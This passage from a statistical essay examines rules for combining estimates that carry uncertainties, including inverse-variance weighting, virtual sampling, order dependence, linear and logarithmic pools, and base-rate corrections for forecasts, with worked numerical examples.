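The second requirement is that the choice of units doesn't affect the result. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every standard deviation by 1.8, but the combined temperature should stay the same. Weights of e^(−σ) don't meet this requirement. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 °C, the two sensors combine to 60.2 °C. In Fahrenheit the standard deviations are 1.8 and 3.6, so the coarse sensor's share of the weight drops from 0.27 to 0.14, and the combined value converts back to 60.6 °C.

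For the shares to stay the same, multiplying both uncertainties by any positive number c must leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. Only ratios matter, so we can set w(1) to 1, and the requirement becomes w(cσ) = w(c) × w(σ). We can write w(2) as 2^(−p). Applying the equation repeatedly then gives w(4) = 2^(−2p) and w(8) = 2^(−3p). It also gives w(√2) = 2^(−p/2), since w(√2) squared must equal w(2). The same reasoning fixes the weight at every fractional power of 2. These powers lie arbitrarily close together, and the weight falls steadily as uncertainty grows, so the weights between them are fixed too. The weight is therefore σ^(−p) for some positive number p.

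The last requirement is that when two independent sources agree and have equal uncertainty σ, their combined uncertainty is σ/√2. By the condition for reuse, the weight at σ/√2 must be twice the weight at σ. With a power function 1/σ^p, that means 2^(p/2) = 2, so p = 2 and the weight is 1/σ².

Gauss made the same connection between squares and repeated observations in his 1809 treatise on the orbits of planets. D'Agostini (2020) quotes the passage in *On a curious bias arising when the √(χ²/ν) scaling prescription is first applied to a sub-sample of the individual results*. When observations differ in accuracy, Gauss weights each by the square of its accuracy. He remarks that the mean of four equally good observations is twice as accurate as a single one, and the mean of nine is three times as accurate.

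Probability enters the derivation through the square root of two, which comes from the variance of an average of two independent errors. A different assumption about how much a second agreeing source reduces the uncertainty would give a different power. For example, if a second equal source halved the uncertainty, p would be 1, which is Cotes's rule. If it left the uncertainty unchanged, no weights could satisfy the condition for reuse, because the second source's weight has to add something. This is often the case, for instance when two experts have read the same report, and then simply adding the weights is wrong.

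### What breaks reuse

The condition for reuse makes the combined uncertainty s depend only on the sources' uncertainties, not on how far apart their values lie. Hamburger's resolution property requires s to depend on that distance too. No rule with falling weights can therefore have resolution and also give the same value in every order, which explains why Hamburger's own rule combines 0, 5 and 10 into different values in different orders.

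D'Agostini found this happening to the mass of the charged kaon, a subatomic particle. The Particle Data Group listed six results, one of which was itself an average of four measurements published in 1988. The standard formula gives those four a combined value of 493.6355 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists use for particle masses) and an uncertainty of 0.0067 MeV. Because the four disagreed somewhat, the experimenters enlarged the uncertainty to 0.011 MeV. This was meant to affect only the uncertainty, but it also cut the weight of their result to a little over a third of what it would have been. The six results average 493.6766 MeV. When D'Agostini replaced the 1988 result with its four original measurements, the average fell by 0.012 MeV to 493.6644 MeV. That drop is more than twice the 0.0055 MeV uncertainty that the standard formula gives for the six-result average. D'Agostini does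 not conclude that the lower figure is right, since the two most precise measurements contradict each other and no weighted average describes them well.

Porter's weights for measurements with two kinds of uncertainty have the same problem. Each weight is 1/(σ² + t²), where σ describes random scatter and t is a guess at the size of a possible bias, caused for instance by an imperfect theory. Three measurements of 60, 60 and 63, each with σ and t equal to 1, average 61 when combined at once. If someone first combines the two that read 60, σ² falls from 1 to 0.5, but t stays at 1 because the two biases may well point the same way. The pair then has a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.67, although the two original weights add up to 1. Adding the third measurement now gives 61.3. Porter accepts this defect and advises physicists to go back to the original measurements whenever they combine several results.

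Reuse can fail even for well-behaved readings if each source calculates its uncertainty from its own scatter. D'Agostini illustrates this with 16 simulated readings from a normal distribution whose true mean is 3. Their plain average is 2.790. The two halves average 3.073 ± 0.399 and 2.507 ± 0.183, which the inverse-variance formula combines into 2.605. Splitting the readings into quarters gives 2.548. D'Agostini leaves readers to work out why. Both halves contain eight readings from the same distribution, so their true uncertainties are equal. They should therefore get equal weight, which gives 2.790 again. The second half got about five times the weight of the first only because its readings happened to fall closer together. A laboratory that also published the number of readings would let others avoid the mistake.

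### Two sources with no uncertainty

The weight 1/σ² is infinite when σ is zero. This causes no difficulty if only one source has zero uncertainty, because that source takes all the weight. It also causes none if two such sources agree, because the average must lie within the range of their estimates and so equals their common value.

If the sources disagree, continuity fails, so Hamburger's claim that virtual sampling has all six properties needs an exception. In the earlier example with sources at 0 and 1, the combined value stayed at 0.2 or 0.8 however small the uncertainties became. If the uncertainty of the source at 1 is r times that of the source at 0, the combined value is 1 ÷ (1 + r²), which can be any number between 0 and 1 depending on r. But Hamburger gives every source with zero variance a sample size of 1, so the combined value is 0.5 when both uncertainties are zero. Rounding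 uncertainties of 0.001 and 0.002 to zero therefore changes the combined value from 0.2 to 0.5.

Other formulas with infinite weights do no better. Suppose a source with zero uncertainty always determines the combined value when the other source has some uncertainty. If the first source reports 0 with zero uncertainty and the second reports 1 with a tiny uncertainty, the combined value is 0. If they swap uncertainties, it is 1. Both situations can be arbitrarily close to the case where both uncertainties are zero, so no combined value for that case makes the rule continuous there.

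A programmer can restore continuity by using weights that stay finite, such as 1/(c² + σ²) for some small fixed number c. With c = 0.1, uncertainties of 0.001 and 0.002 give a combined value of almost exactly 0.5, and two uncertainties of zero give 0.5. But a source with zero uncertainty no longer determines the combined value by itself. When the other source has an uncertainty of 0.2, the exact source gets only five sixths of the weight, and the combined value is 0.17 instead of 0.

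Finite weights also make it hard to reuse a combined value as a new source. The largest possible weight here is 1/c², or 100, so two sources with zero uncertainty have a total weight of 200, and no uncertainty that a laboratory could publish corresponds to that weight. The same problem arises for every weight function with an upper limit, so any rule whose results can serve as new sources must have unlimited weights, and it must break down when two completely certain sources disagree. A program can avoid the problem internally by storing the running total of the weights instead of an uncertainty, but that doesn't help someone who has only the published value and its uncertainty.

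If a quantity has one true value, two different estimates with zero stated uncertainty cannot both be right. At least one of the stated uncertainties is wrong, and no choice of weights can show which. Hamburger mentions, without developing the idea, that sharp disagreement between confident, supposedly reliable sources may be a reason to reassess their reliability.

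## How uncertain should the combined estimate be?

Inverse-variance weighting gives the same combined uncertainty whether the sources agree or disagree. Suppose one source reports 0 ± 1 and another 1 ± 2, where the number after ± is the stated standard deviation. The combined value is 0.2, with a standard deviation of √0.8, or about 0.89. If the second source reports 10 ± 2 instead, the combined value moves to 2 but its standard deviation stays at 0.89, even though the combined value is now two standard deviations from the first report and four from the second.

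Lyons and Chapon (2017), in *Combining parameter values or p-values*, make the same point for physicists: combining 0 ± 3 with z ± 3 gives about ± 2 whether z is 1 or 7. Bayesian updating often ignores disagreement in the same way. When data contradict a prior belief, the usual calculation averages the two, and Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, object that the posterior variance does not reflect the conflict, "giving a false sense of certainty". *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) describes a similar problem in machine-learning programs that merge several kinds of input. When two confident inputs conflict, the merged uncertainty stays low, although ideally it would rise.

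The standard formula is still correct if the stated uncertainties are. When errors are independent and normal, the gap between two readings carries no information about the error of their inverse-variance average. Someone who fully trusts the stated uncertainties should therefore report ± 0.89 for both pairs and attribute the gap of 10 to chance. But a gap that wide would occur by chance in only about one in 130,000 pairs, so most people would sooner doubt one of the stated uncertainties. A rule with resolution, the property that closer agreement lowers the combined uncertainty, takes that doubt into account.

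### Virtual sampling, step by step

Hamburger wanted the combined uncertainty to reflect the sources' own uncertainties, their disagreement and their number. The first three steps of virtual sampling are the familiar ones that give the combined value, and the last three measure how precisely the pooled sample fixes its mean:

1. Call the lowest variance v*.
2. Give each source a sample size of v* divided by its own variance. Call the sum of these sizes n.
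3. Average the values, weighted by sample size, to get the combined value m.
4. For each source, add v* to the squared distance between its value and m. The sum is the average squared distance from m of readings that scatter around the source's value with variance v*.
5. Average the results of step 4, again weighted by sample size. This average is the variance of the pooled readings.
6. Divide by n, because the mean of n readings has 1/n of their variance. The square root is the combined uncertainty.

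For the two pairs of sources the steps give:

| | 0 ± 1 and 1 ± 2 | 0 ± 1 and 10 ± 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance v* | 1 | 1 |
| Sample sizes | 1 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Their sum n | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Combined value m | 0.2 | 2 |
| Step 4, each source | 1.04 and 1.64 | 5 and 65 |
| Step 5, pooled variance | 1.16 | 17 |
| Step 6, combined variance | 0.928 | 13.6 |
| Combined uncertainty | 0.96 | 3.69 |

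Virtual sampling thus has the resolution property, but it can also leave the user less certain after a second opinion than after the first. For two sources with the same uncertainty σ whose values differ by d, the combined variance is σ²/2 + d²/8, which is below σ² only if d is less than 2σ. Two sensors with correctly stated uncertainties and normal errors will differ by more than 2σ about 16% of the time. Hamburger accepts this, and says that the maxim "information diminishes uncertainty" need hold only for individual sources, not for the combined result.

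### A shorter formula

The six steps reduce to one line. Step 5 gives v* plus the weighted average of the squared distances from m. Each sample size is v*/σᵢ², so the pooled variance is v* × (1 + Q/n), where

Q = (x₁ − m)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − m)²/σ₂² + …

Step 6 divides this by n. Since n is v* times the summed precisions, v*/n is the standard variance, and therefore

combined variance = standard variance × (1 + Q/n)

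Q is 0.2 for the first pair and 20 for the second. The formula gives 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.928 for the first and 0.8 × 17 = 13.6 for the second, as before.

Q measures how much the sources disagree relative to their uncertainties. Physicists usually write it as χ² (chi-squared), and medical statisticians call it Cochran's Q. According to *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis I. The One Parameter Case* (2009), reviewers most often use it to check whether trials' results are similar enough to combine into a single effect.

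Some disagreement is normal, so Q needs a benchmark. *Simulations for the Q statistic with constant and inverse variance weights* (2022) contains a formula for the average of Q under any fixed weights. If the sources share one true value and q is a source's share of the total weight, the average is the total weight times the sum, over all sources, of q(1 − q) times the source's variance. With inverse-variance weights, the total weight times q is one divided by the variance, so the variances cancel, leaving the sum of (1 − q). The shares add up to one, so for N sources the average of Q is N − 1. If the errors are also normal and the stated uncertainties are exactly right, Q follows a known distribution, so a reviewer can calculate how often chance alone would produce a value at least as large as the one observed.

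The ratio of Q to N − 1 has to be judged alongside the number of sources. D'Agostini calculates that chance makes Q at least twice its average 14% of the time with three sources, but only 0.09% of the time with 31. For the six published results for the mass of the charged kaon, Q is 22.9 and its average is 5. Chance would produce a Q that large in fewer than one in a thousand sets. Here n is 1.63, so virtual sampling would increase the standard uncertainty from 0.0055 MeV to 0.021 MeV.

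### Ordinary scatter counted twice

Virtual sampling enlarges the uncertainty even when the stated uncertainties are correct. If N sources all have the same, correctly stated uncertainty, then n equals N and Q averages N − 1, so the rule multiplies the standard variance by 1 + (N − 1)/N on average. The factor is 1.5 for two sources, 1.9 for ten and 1.99 for a hundred. The standard variance is the true variance of the average in this case, so with many sources the rule overstates the true variance by nearly a factor of two. For a hundred thermometers, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, but virtual sampling gives about 0.28 °C.

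The excess comes from step 4, which counts each thermometer's random error twice. In the sampling analogy, each of these thermometers is a sample of one reading, with no scatter within it, so all of its random error appears in its distance from the other readings. Step 4 adds the square of that distance but also adds v* for scatter within the sample.

Setting v* to a hundred times the lowest variance would treat each thermometer as a sample of a hundred readings and cut the excess to 1%. Hamburger notes that redefining v* doesn't change the combined value, but it greatly changes the combined uncertainty. With v* a hundred times larger, 0 ± 1 and 10 ± 2 combine to an uncertainty of 0.96 instead of 3.69, so the rule barely increases the uncertainty even when the estimates clearly contradict each other. Scale factors and random-effects weighting avoid the double count by adding nothing unless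 Q exceeds N − 1.

### Nine properties out of ten

Hamburger claims that virtual sampling has all ten properties. The six that concern the combined value follow from its weights, except that continuity fails when two completely certain sources disagree. The formal statement of ignorance covers both the combined value and the combined uncertainty. Virtual sampling satisfies it for both, because a source's contributions to the summed precision, Q and n all go to zero as its uncertainty grows without limit.

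Support holds because Q is zero when the sources agree, which leaves the standard variance, and that variance falls with every new source. Resolution holds because Q falls when two values move towards m without changing m.

Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. Hamburger imagines a growing number N of sources with the same stated uncertainty σ, whose values come from one fixed distribution. As N grows, the combined uncertainty must approach a limit that does not depend on σ. Virtual sampling meets this requirement because its combined variance is (σ² + S²)/N, where S² is the variance of the values around m, and this goes to zero whatever σ is. But the argument for sufficiency was that a very large number of sources would confirm their disagreement, and virtual sampling averages that disagreement away.

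Composition fails. It requires the combined uncertainty to rise when the source nearest the combined value becomes less certain and nothing else changes. Take three sources with values 0, 10 and −10 and variances 1, 1.5 and 1.5:

- The combined value is 0 and the standard variance is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) = 0.429.
- Q is 100/1.5 + 100/1.5 = 133.3, and n is 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2.33.
- The combined variance is 0.429 × (1 + 133.3/2.33) = 24.9.

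If the variance of the source at 0 rises to 1.5, the combined value is still 0 and Q is still 133.3, but the standard variance becomes 0.5 and n becomes 3. The combined variance is then 0.5 × (1 + 133.3/3) = 22.7. Making the central source less certain has made the combined estimate more certain, which violates composition.

In the proof, Hamburger first argues, correctly, that the pooled variance from step 5 rises. In the example it goes from 58.1 to 68.2. Hamburger then states that n falls when a source becomes less certain, but this is true only if the most certain source's variance stays the same. The sample sizes are proportional to v*, so when the most certain source loses certainty, v* rises and every other source's sample size grows. Here n rises by 29% and the pooled variance by only 17%, so the pooled variance divided by n falls.

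The effect also appears with other variances. With the outer variances fixed at 1.5, central variances of 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 3 give combined variances of 25.4, 24.9, 22.7 and 32.6. The combined variance stops falling once the central source is no longer the most certain one, because v* then stops changing.

### Two repairs and what they cost

One fix is to replace v* with a reference variance r that is the same for every problem. Then n falls whenever any source becomes less certain, and the proof holds. With r = 1, the combined variance in the example rises from 24.9 to 33.8. The revised rule has all ten properties, again except for the break in continuity.

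It is still a bad rule, because r sets the scale on which disagreement matters and the user has no basis in the problem for choosing it. The combined variance becomes V + V²Q/r, where V is the standard variance. The extra term nearly vanishes when two very confident sources contradict each other, because V² is so small, but it is enormous when two vague sources differ by an unremarkable amount.

Another repair keeps v* but divides only v* by n in step 6, leaving the disagreement undivided. The combined variance is then V × (1 + Q), which rises from 57.6 to 67.2 in the example. The table compares the combined uncertainties under all four rules.

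| Sources | Standard formula | Virtual sampling | Fixed reference, r = 1 | Undivided disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 1 and 1 ± 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0 ± 1 and 10 ± 2 | 0.89 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 4.10 |
| 0 ± 0.01 and 10 ± 0.01 | 0.007 | 3.54 | 0.036 | 5.00 |
| 0 ± 10 and 10 ± 10 | 7.07 | 7.91 | 36.1 | 8.66 |

The undivided rule also has all ten properties, and it meets sufficiency in the spirit of the original argument, since the combined variance approaches the variance of the sources' values as the number of sources grows. So Hamburger was right that the ten properties are compatible, although virtual sampling does not prove it. But the undivided rule describes how widely opinions are spread, not how far their average is likely to be from the truth. It would give the hundred thermometers with standard deviations of 2 °C a combined uncertainty of about 2 °C, the same as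 for a single thermometer.

### The order of combination

Virtual sampling combines 0, 5 and 10 into different values depending on which two sources come first. The order also matters when sources barely disagree, and it can change the uncertainty as well as the value. Three sources at 0, 1 and 2, each ± 1, give 1.00 ± 0.75 when combined all at once. Combining 0 and 1 first gives 0.50 ± 0.79, and adding 2 then gives 1.08 ± 0.84. Starting with 1 and 2 gives 0.92 ± 0.84. Starting with 0 and 2 gives the right value but a smaller uncertainty, 1.00 ± 0.71.

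The combined uncertainty can depend on whether measurements are combined all at once or in stages. When D'Agostini combined all nine kaon measurements at once and enlarged the uncertainty for their disagreement, the result was 493.664 ± 0.011 MeV. Combining the eight from before 1990 first, enlarging the uncertainty, then adding the 1991 result and enlarging again gave 493.671 ± 0.028 MeV, an uncertainty about two and a half times as large from the same data.

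*Une nouvelle règle de combinaison répartissant le conflit* (2008) gives a starker example, in which the result of combining expert classifications depends on the order. One expert is certain that an object belongs to class A, and two others are certain that it belongs to class B. The combination rule divides conflicting belief between the classes. If it combines the A expert with one B expert first, it gives 50% to each class, and adding the other B expert gives 25% to A and 75% to B. If it combines the two B experts first, it gives 100% to B, and adding the A expert gives 50% to each.

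### Why no rule escapes

Three sources, two that agree and one that does not, are enough to show that the problem is general. We have already seen that rules that can also average all the sources directly cannot resolve it if published results must be reusable. The following argument does not rely on averaging all the sources directly, so it also covers programs that only merge two estimates at a time. It assumes that the combined value is a weighted average with monotone weights, and that a program passes on only this value and its uncertainty.

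Suppose sources A, B and C have weights w_A, w_B and w_C, and B and C report the same value. If we measure everything relative to that value, B and C are at 0 and A is at some other point a.

Suppose the program combines A with B first. The result lies at a × w_A ÷ (w_A + w_B) and has some combined uncertainty s, which gives it a weight of w(s) in the next step. Adding C, which is at 0, pulls the value down to

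a × [w_A ÷ (w_A + w_B)] × [w(s) ÷ (w(s) + w_C)]

Suppose instead that the program combines B with C first. The result lies at 0, with some combined uncertainty t and a weight of w(t). Adding A gives

a × w_A ÷ (w_A + w(t))

If the order makes no difference, these two expressions are equal, and cancelling a and w_A leaves

w(s) ÷ (w(s) + w_C) = (w_A + w_B) ÷ (w_A + w(t))

If A moves further from B and no stated uncertainty changes, the right-hand side stays the same, because t is the combined uncertainty of B and C, and neither of them has moved. The left-hand side must then stay the same too. It rises whenever w(s) rises, so w(s) is unchanged, and since a larger uncertainty always means a smaller weight, s is also unchanged. The combined uncertainty of A and B is therefore the same however far apart they are, so a rule that gives the same value in every order cannot have the resolution property.

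With virtual sampling, the discrepancy depends on how far A is from the others. If all three uncertainties are 1 and A is at 1, the two orders give 0.31 and 0.33. If A is at 10, they give 0.36 and 3.33.

One of the functions that Eick proposed for probability intervals does the opposite. It is for clues that interpret the same evidence, and it weights each interval by the reciprocal of its width. For intervals whose widths add up to at most 1, the combined width is the product of the two widths divided by their sum, so the reciprocals of the widths add up as precisions do. Eick reports that this function gives the same result in any order as long as the intervals are no wider than 0.5. The drawback is that [0.1, 0.2] and [0.8, 0.9] combine to [0.475, 0.525], which is half as wide as either clue and centred on a probability that both exclude.

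### Passing on more than two numbers

The conflict disappears if the program passes on a third quantity. Disagreement within groups of sources adds up in a simple way. If one group has combined value m₁, standard variance V₁ and disagreement Q₁, and another has m₂, V₂ and Q₂, then for all the sources together

Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + (m₁ − m₂)² ÷ (V₁ + V₂)

For the sources at 0, 1 and 2, combining the first two gives m = 0.5, V = 0.5 and Q = 0.5. Adding the third gives Q = 0.5 + 1.5²/1.5 = 2, the same as combining all three at once. A program that stores m, V, Q and the lowest variance so far can use V for the weights and apply the virtual-sampling formula only when the combined uncertainty is needed. The final answer is 1.00 ± 0.75 regardless of the order in which the sources are added.

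*Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* describes a similar device for belief functions, which assign degrees of belief to sets of possible answers. Several rules for redistributing conflict between sources depend on the order of combination, but become nearly independent of it if the program also stores a simpler running result in which the conflict has not yet been redistributed. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, find that automated reasoning, where several proofs may support one conclusion, also requires storing more than a running result. Combining the probabilities of three or more proofs two at a time loses information, because the proofs may share uncertain premises. A program that records which premises each proof uses can calculate the probability that at least one proof holds.

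Tammet and colleagues also explain why the later version of the MYCIN rule for combining conflicting evidence does not depend on order, even though it stores a single number. The rule gives each clue a strength between −1 and 1, negative if the clue counts against the claim. It converts a positive strength x to −ln(1 − x) and a negative one to ln(1 + x), adds the converted numbers, and converts the total back. Clues of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 give 0.5 in any order. A rule that subtracts opposing strengths directly gives 0.25 if the two supporting clues are combined first, and 0.5 if a supporting clue is combined with the opposing one first. MYCIN's rule is no exception to the proof above, because a strength is not an estimate of a quantity with a separate uncertainty. Opposing clues cancel, so a result of 0 does not distinguish strong, balanced evidence from no evidence.

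Bayesian methods can represent the extra information with a set of priors. Walter and Coolen estimate the probability that a trial succeeds, and let the strength of the prior belief, measured in imaginary trials, vary over a range. Suppose an engineer puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives this opinion the weight of 2 to 8 trials. If 4 of 8 real trials succeed, the estimates run from 0.45 to 0.55. If all 8 succeed, they run from 0.70 to 0.92. If the engineer had fixed the strength at 8 trials, the second range would have been 0.70 to 0.80, no wider than the first. Uncertainty about the weights therefore has little effect unless the prior and the data conflict, when it can widen the range considerably. The order of the trials doesn't affect the result, because each trial adds to the same running counts for every prior in the set.

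D'Agostini recommends that published measurements include the whole likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data for each possible true value. Anyone can then combine independent experiments just by multiplying their likelihood functions. A value and an uncertainty are an adequate substitute only when the likelihood is close to a normal curve and the two numbers describe that curve. If someone has already enlarged the uncertainty because measurements disagreed, it no longer describes the curve.

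## How do other ways of combining estimates fare on the same properties?

Many common ways of combining estimates don't use variances. They include taking the plain average or the median, finding a range that everyone accepts, and merging whole probability distributions. Most of these methods let a source that provides no information change the answer.

### Averages and medians

The two sensors' readings of 61 °C and 58 °C average 59.5 °C. Adding the uninformed guess of 0 °C lowers the plain average to 39.7 °C, however large the guess's stated uncertainty. A very uncertain source also makes the plain average more uncertain. If errors are independent, the average of an estimate with an uncertainty of ± 1 and another with ± 100 has an uncertainty of √(1 + 10,000) ÷ 2, or about ± 50.

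The median is less sensitive to outliers, which is why *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists it among the ways to merge opinions. Here the guess lowers the median from 59.5 °C to 58 °C, and a guess of minus a million degrees would lower it no further. But the guess still has an effect, because the median ignores how much each source knows. Three people who all guessed 0 °C would outnumber the sensors and bring the median to 0 °C.

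A weighted median accounts for the stated uncertainties by counting each source in proportion to its precision. With two sources, it picks the more certain one. If the coarse sensor's uncertainty fell from just above the fine sensor's to just below it, the combined value would jump from 61 °C to 58 °C. The weighted median therefore has the ignorance property but lacks continuity.

### Intervals that overlap and intervals that cover

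Hamburger tested two rules that treat an estimate such as 0 ± 1 as the interval from −1 to 1. The first keeps only the values that lie in every source's interval. The intervals 0 ± 1 and 1.5 ± 1 overlap between 0.5 and 1, so the combined estimate is 0.75 ± 0.25. If both sources had reported 0 ± 1, the result would have been 0 ± 1, which is four times as wide, even though the sources agree. The intervals 0 ± 1 and 3 ± 1 don't overlap, so the rule gives no answer.

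Intersection makes sense if every interval is guaranteed to contain the truth. The truth then lies between 0.5 and 1, and disagreement is informative because each source rules out part of the other's range. Intersection also handles ignorance well, since an interval wide enough to contain the others changes neither the value nor the uncertainty. But an interval of one standard deviation on either side of a reading carries no such guarantee. With normal errors, about 32% of readings miss the truth by more than one standard deviation, so the chance that ten such intervals all contain it is only about 2%.

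The second rule takes the smallest interval that covers all the sources. For 0 ± 1 and 1.5 ± 1 this is 0.75 ± 1.75. If the fine sensor reports 61 ± 1 and the guesser reports 0 ± 100, the result is 0 ± 100, as if the sensor didn't exist. The rule also reverses the certainty property. The sensors' reports of 61 ± 1 and 58 ± 2 combine to 59 ± 3. If the coarse sensor's uncertainty falls to ± 1, the combined value rises to 59.5 °C, further from that sensor's reading of 58 °C even though the sensor has become more reliable.

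Some philosophers defend a similar rule for probabilities. If one person puts an event at 20% and another at 40%, the group's opinion becomes the whole range from 20% to 40%. Elkin and Pettigrew find that this rule meets all but one of their axioms, and that keeping the set of individual opinions meets every one. They also note that one expert with an extreme and badly supported view can stretch the range to something like 1% to 99%, which is almost useless to a policymaker. Neither rule has weights that could limit that expert's influence. Their axioms include no counterpart to Hamburger's ignorance property, so this weakness doesn't count against a rule.

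### Averaging whole distributions

A source can report a full probability distribution instead of a value and an uncertainty. In the *linear pool* of these distributions, the probability of each possible value is a weighted average of the probabilities the sources give it. Drawing a number from the pool is equivalent to picking a source at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then drawing a value from that source's distribution. According to Knüppel and Krüger (2019), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia both combine economists' forecasts this way in their surveys.

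The variance of the linear pool has two parts:

combined variance = average of the sources' variances + average squared distance of their values from the combined value

With equal weights, the linear pool combines 0 ± 1 and 1.5 ± 1 into 0.75 ± 1.25, with a variance of 1 + 0.56. Closer agreement would shrink the 0.56, so the linear pool has the resolution property. It lacks the support property, because ten sources that all report 0 ± 1 still combine to 0 ± 1. It also lacks the ignorance property, because sources of ± 1 and ± 100 that agree on the value give an average variance of 5,000.5, or about ± 71.

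Weighting the pool by inverse variance doesn't fully solve this. The ignorant source gets a weight of only 1/10,001, but the pool multiplies that weight by a variance of 10,000, which adds almost 1 to the total variance. The result is ± 1.41 instead of ± 1, and it stays there however ignorant that source becomes. This extra uncertainty disappears only if weights fall faster than 1/σ².

The linear pool preserves the separate peaks of conflicting estimates, which other rules lose. If two sources report 0 ± 1 and 10 ± 1, the pooled distribution peaks at 0 and 10, with almost nothing in between. That suits someone who believes one source is right and the other badly wrong. The pool's mean and standard deviation, 5 ± 5.1, don't show the two peaks. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* cites a 1981 result by Weerahandi and Zidek that averaging normal distributions works poorly when they lie far apart,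 as experts' early estimates of climate change did.

Knüppel and Krüger also prove that the linear pool overstates uncertainty when every source states its own uncertainty correctly. The Diversity Prediction Theorem helps to explain why. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate it with three people at a fair who guess the weight of a marrow as 100, 94 and 93 kg, when it actually weighs 91 kg. Their squared errors are 81, 9 and 4, which average 31.3. The average guess, 95.7 kg, has a squared error of 21.8. The difference, about 9.6, equals the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean, which measures how much they disagree. The more the guesses differ, the more their average improves on a typical guess. If sources state their variances correctly, the expected squared error of their average is therefore the average variance minus the expected disagreement, but the linear pool adds the disagreement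 instead of subtracting it.

Suppose a quantity is the sum of three independent parts, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One forecaster sees the first part and another sees the second, so each correctly states a variance of 2. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of 1.5, but the linear pool's variance averages 2.5. The size of the disagreement is also unrelated to the size of the error here, so a user has no reason to trust the average more when the forecasters agree. Knüppel and Krüger recommend dropping the disagreement term, which would give a variance of 2 in this example. This "centered" pool forecast inflation and stock returns better than the linear pool did, but it gives up resolution.

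### Multiplying distributions

The *logarithmic pool* raises each source's distribution to a power and multiplies the results. The powers add up to one, so two equally weighted sources each get a power of ½. For normal distributions, de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021) show in *Combining probability distributions* that a source with power α and variance σ² has a weight of α/σ² in the combined value, and that these weights add up to the combined precision.

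With equal powers, the combined value is the inverse-variance average, but the combined precision is the average of the sources' precisions instead of their sum. Sources of ± 1 and ± 100 combine to ± 1.41, so the ± 100 source nearly doubles the variance while barely changing the value. One source of ± 1 and nine of ± 100 combine to ± 3.2.

The width of a logarithmic pool of normal distributions also doesn't depend on how much they disagree. De Carvalho and colleagues pooled six studies of how common HIV was among men who have sex with men in Brazil. The estimates ranged from 7% to 24%. With equal powers, the pooled estimate was 12.2%, and its 95% interval ran only from 9.9% to 14.5%, although two of the six studies, with 461 and 1,165 participants, found 24%.

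If every power is 1, multiplying the distributions is the Bayesian calculation behind inverse-variance weighting. Precisions add, and ± 1 combined with ± 100 gives ± 1.00. Smaller powers allow for the possibility that sources share evidence. Suppose two people each have a private thermometer reading and have both seen a third, and each of the three readings has a precision of 1. Each person reports a precision of 2, and the correct combined precision is 3. Multiplying at full weight gives 4 because it counts the shared reading twice. The logarithmic pool, with powers of 1/2, gives 2 because it counts the shared reading once but each private reading only half.

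Dietrich and List accordingly recommend the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information and full multiplication when each person's information is private. They conclude that partial overlap needs a more complicated rule. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example of how the logarithmic pool loses evidence when information is private. If one person sees 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another sees 80 in 200, the pooled opinion is the one they would reach after 50 heads in 150 tosses, even though together they saw 100 in 300.

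The table shows how each rule treats two sources that disagree, and then an informed and an ignorant source that happen to report the same value.

| Rule | 0 ± 1 and 1.5 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 and 0 ± 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.75 ± 0.71 | 0 ± 50 |
| Intersecting intervals | 0.75 ± 0.25 | 0 ± 1 |
| Covering intervals | 0.75 ± 1.75 | 0 ± 100 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.75 ± 1.25 | 0 ± 71 |
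| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.75 ± 1.00 | 0 ± 1.41 |
| Multiplying at full weight (inverse variance) | 0.75 ± 0.71 | 0 ± 1.00 |

### What a forecaster who knows nothing should report

For a yes/no event, such as rain tomorrow, a forecaster usually reports a single probability with no measure of its uncertainty. Suppose a well-informed forecaster says 0.9 and an uninformed one says 0.5. The average is 0.70. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which gives 3 to 1, or 0.75. Full multiplication takes the product of the odds, 9 to 1, which leaves the informed forecast at 0.90.

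Philosophers call the product rule "upco". In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) proposed it as part of a family of rules for adjusting your probabilities after learning someone else's. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that when the opinions concern an objective chance, such as the bias of a coin, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

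The product rule ignores the uninformed forecaster only because that forecaster said 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a particular case can still know how often such events happen. If it rains on 10% of days, an uninformed forecaster should say 0.1. The product rule then combines this with the informed forecaster's 0.9 to give 0.5, cancelling the informed forecast.

Dietrich and List show how to correct this when everyone starts from the same base rate. Each forecaster's odds are the base odds multiplied by the strength of that forecaster's own evidence. The product of two forecasters' odds therefore includes the base odds twice, and one of them has to come out again:

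combined odds = first forecaster's odds × second forecaster's odds ÷ base odds

With more forecasters, the divisor is the base odds raised to the power of one less than the number of forecasters. When the base rate is 10%, the formula combines 0.9 and 0.1 into odds of 9 × 1/9 ÷ 1/9 = 9, or a probability of 0.9, as it should. A forecaster who says 0.5 at that base rate must have strong evidence for rain, and the formula combines 0.9 and 0.5 into about 0.99.

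The same correction works for quantities. The two engineers who both reported 55 °C had each used the same records (50 ± 2 °C). Each report has a precision of 0.5 and the records have 0.25, so counting the records once gives a combined precision of 0.75. The combined value is (0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 55 − 0.25 × 50) ÷ 0.75 = 56.7 °C, which matches the result from the raw data. Someone who knew only the records would report 50 ± 2 °C, and adding that report would rightly leave the combined estimate unchanged.

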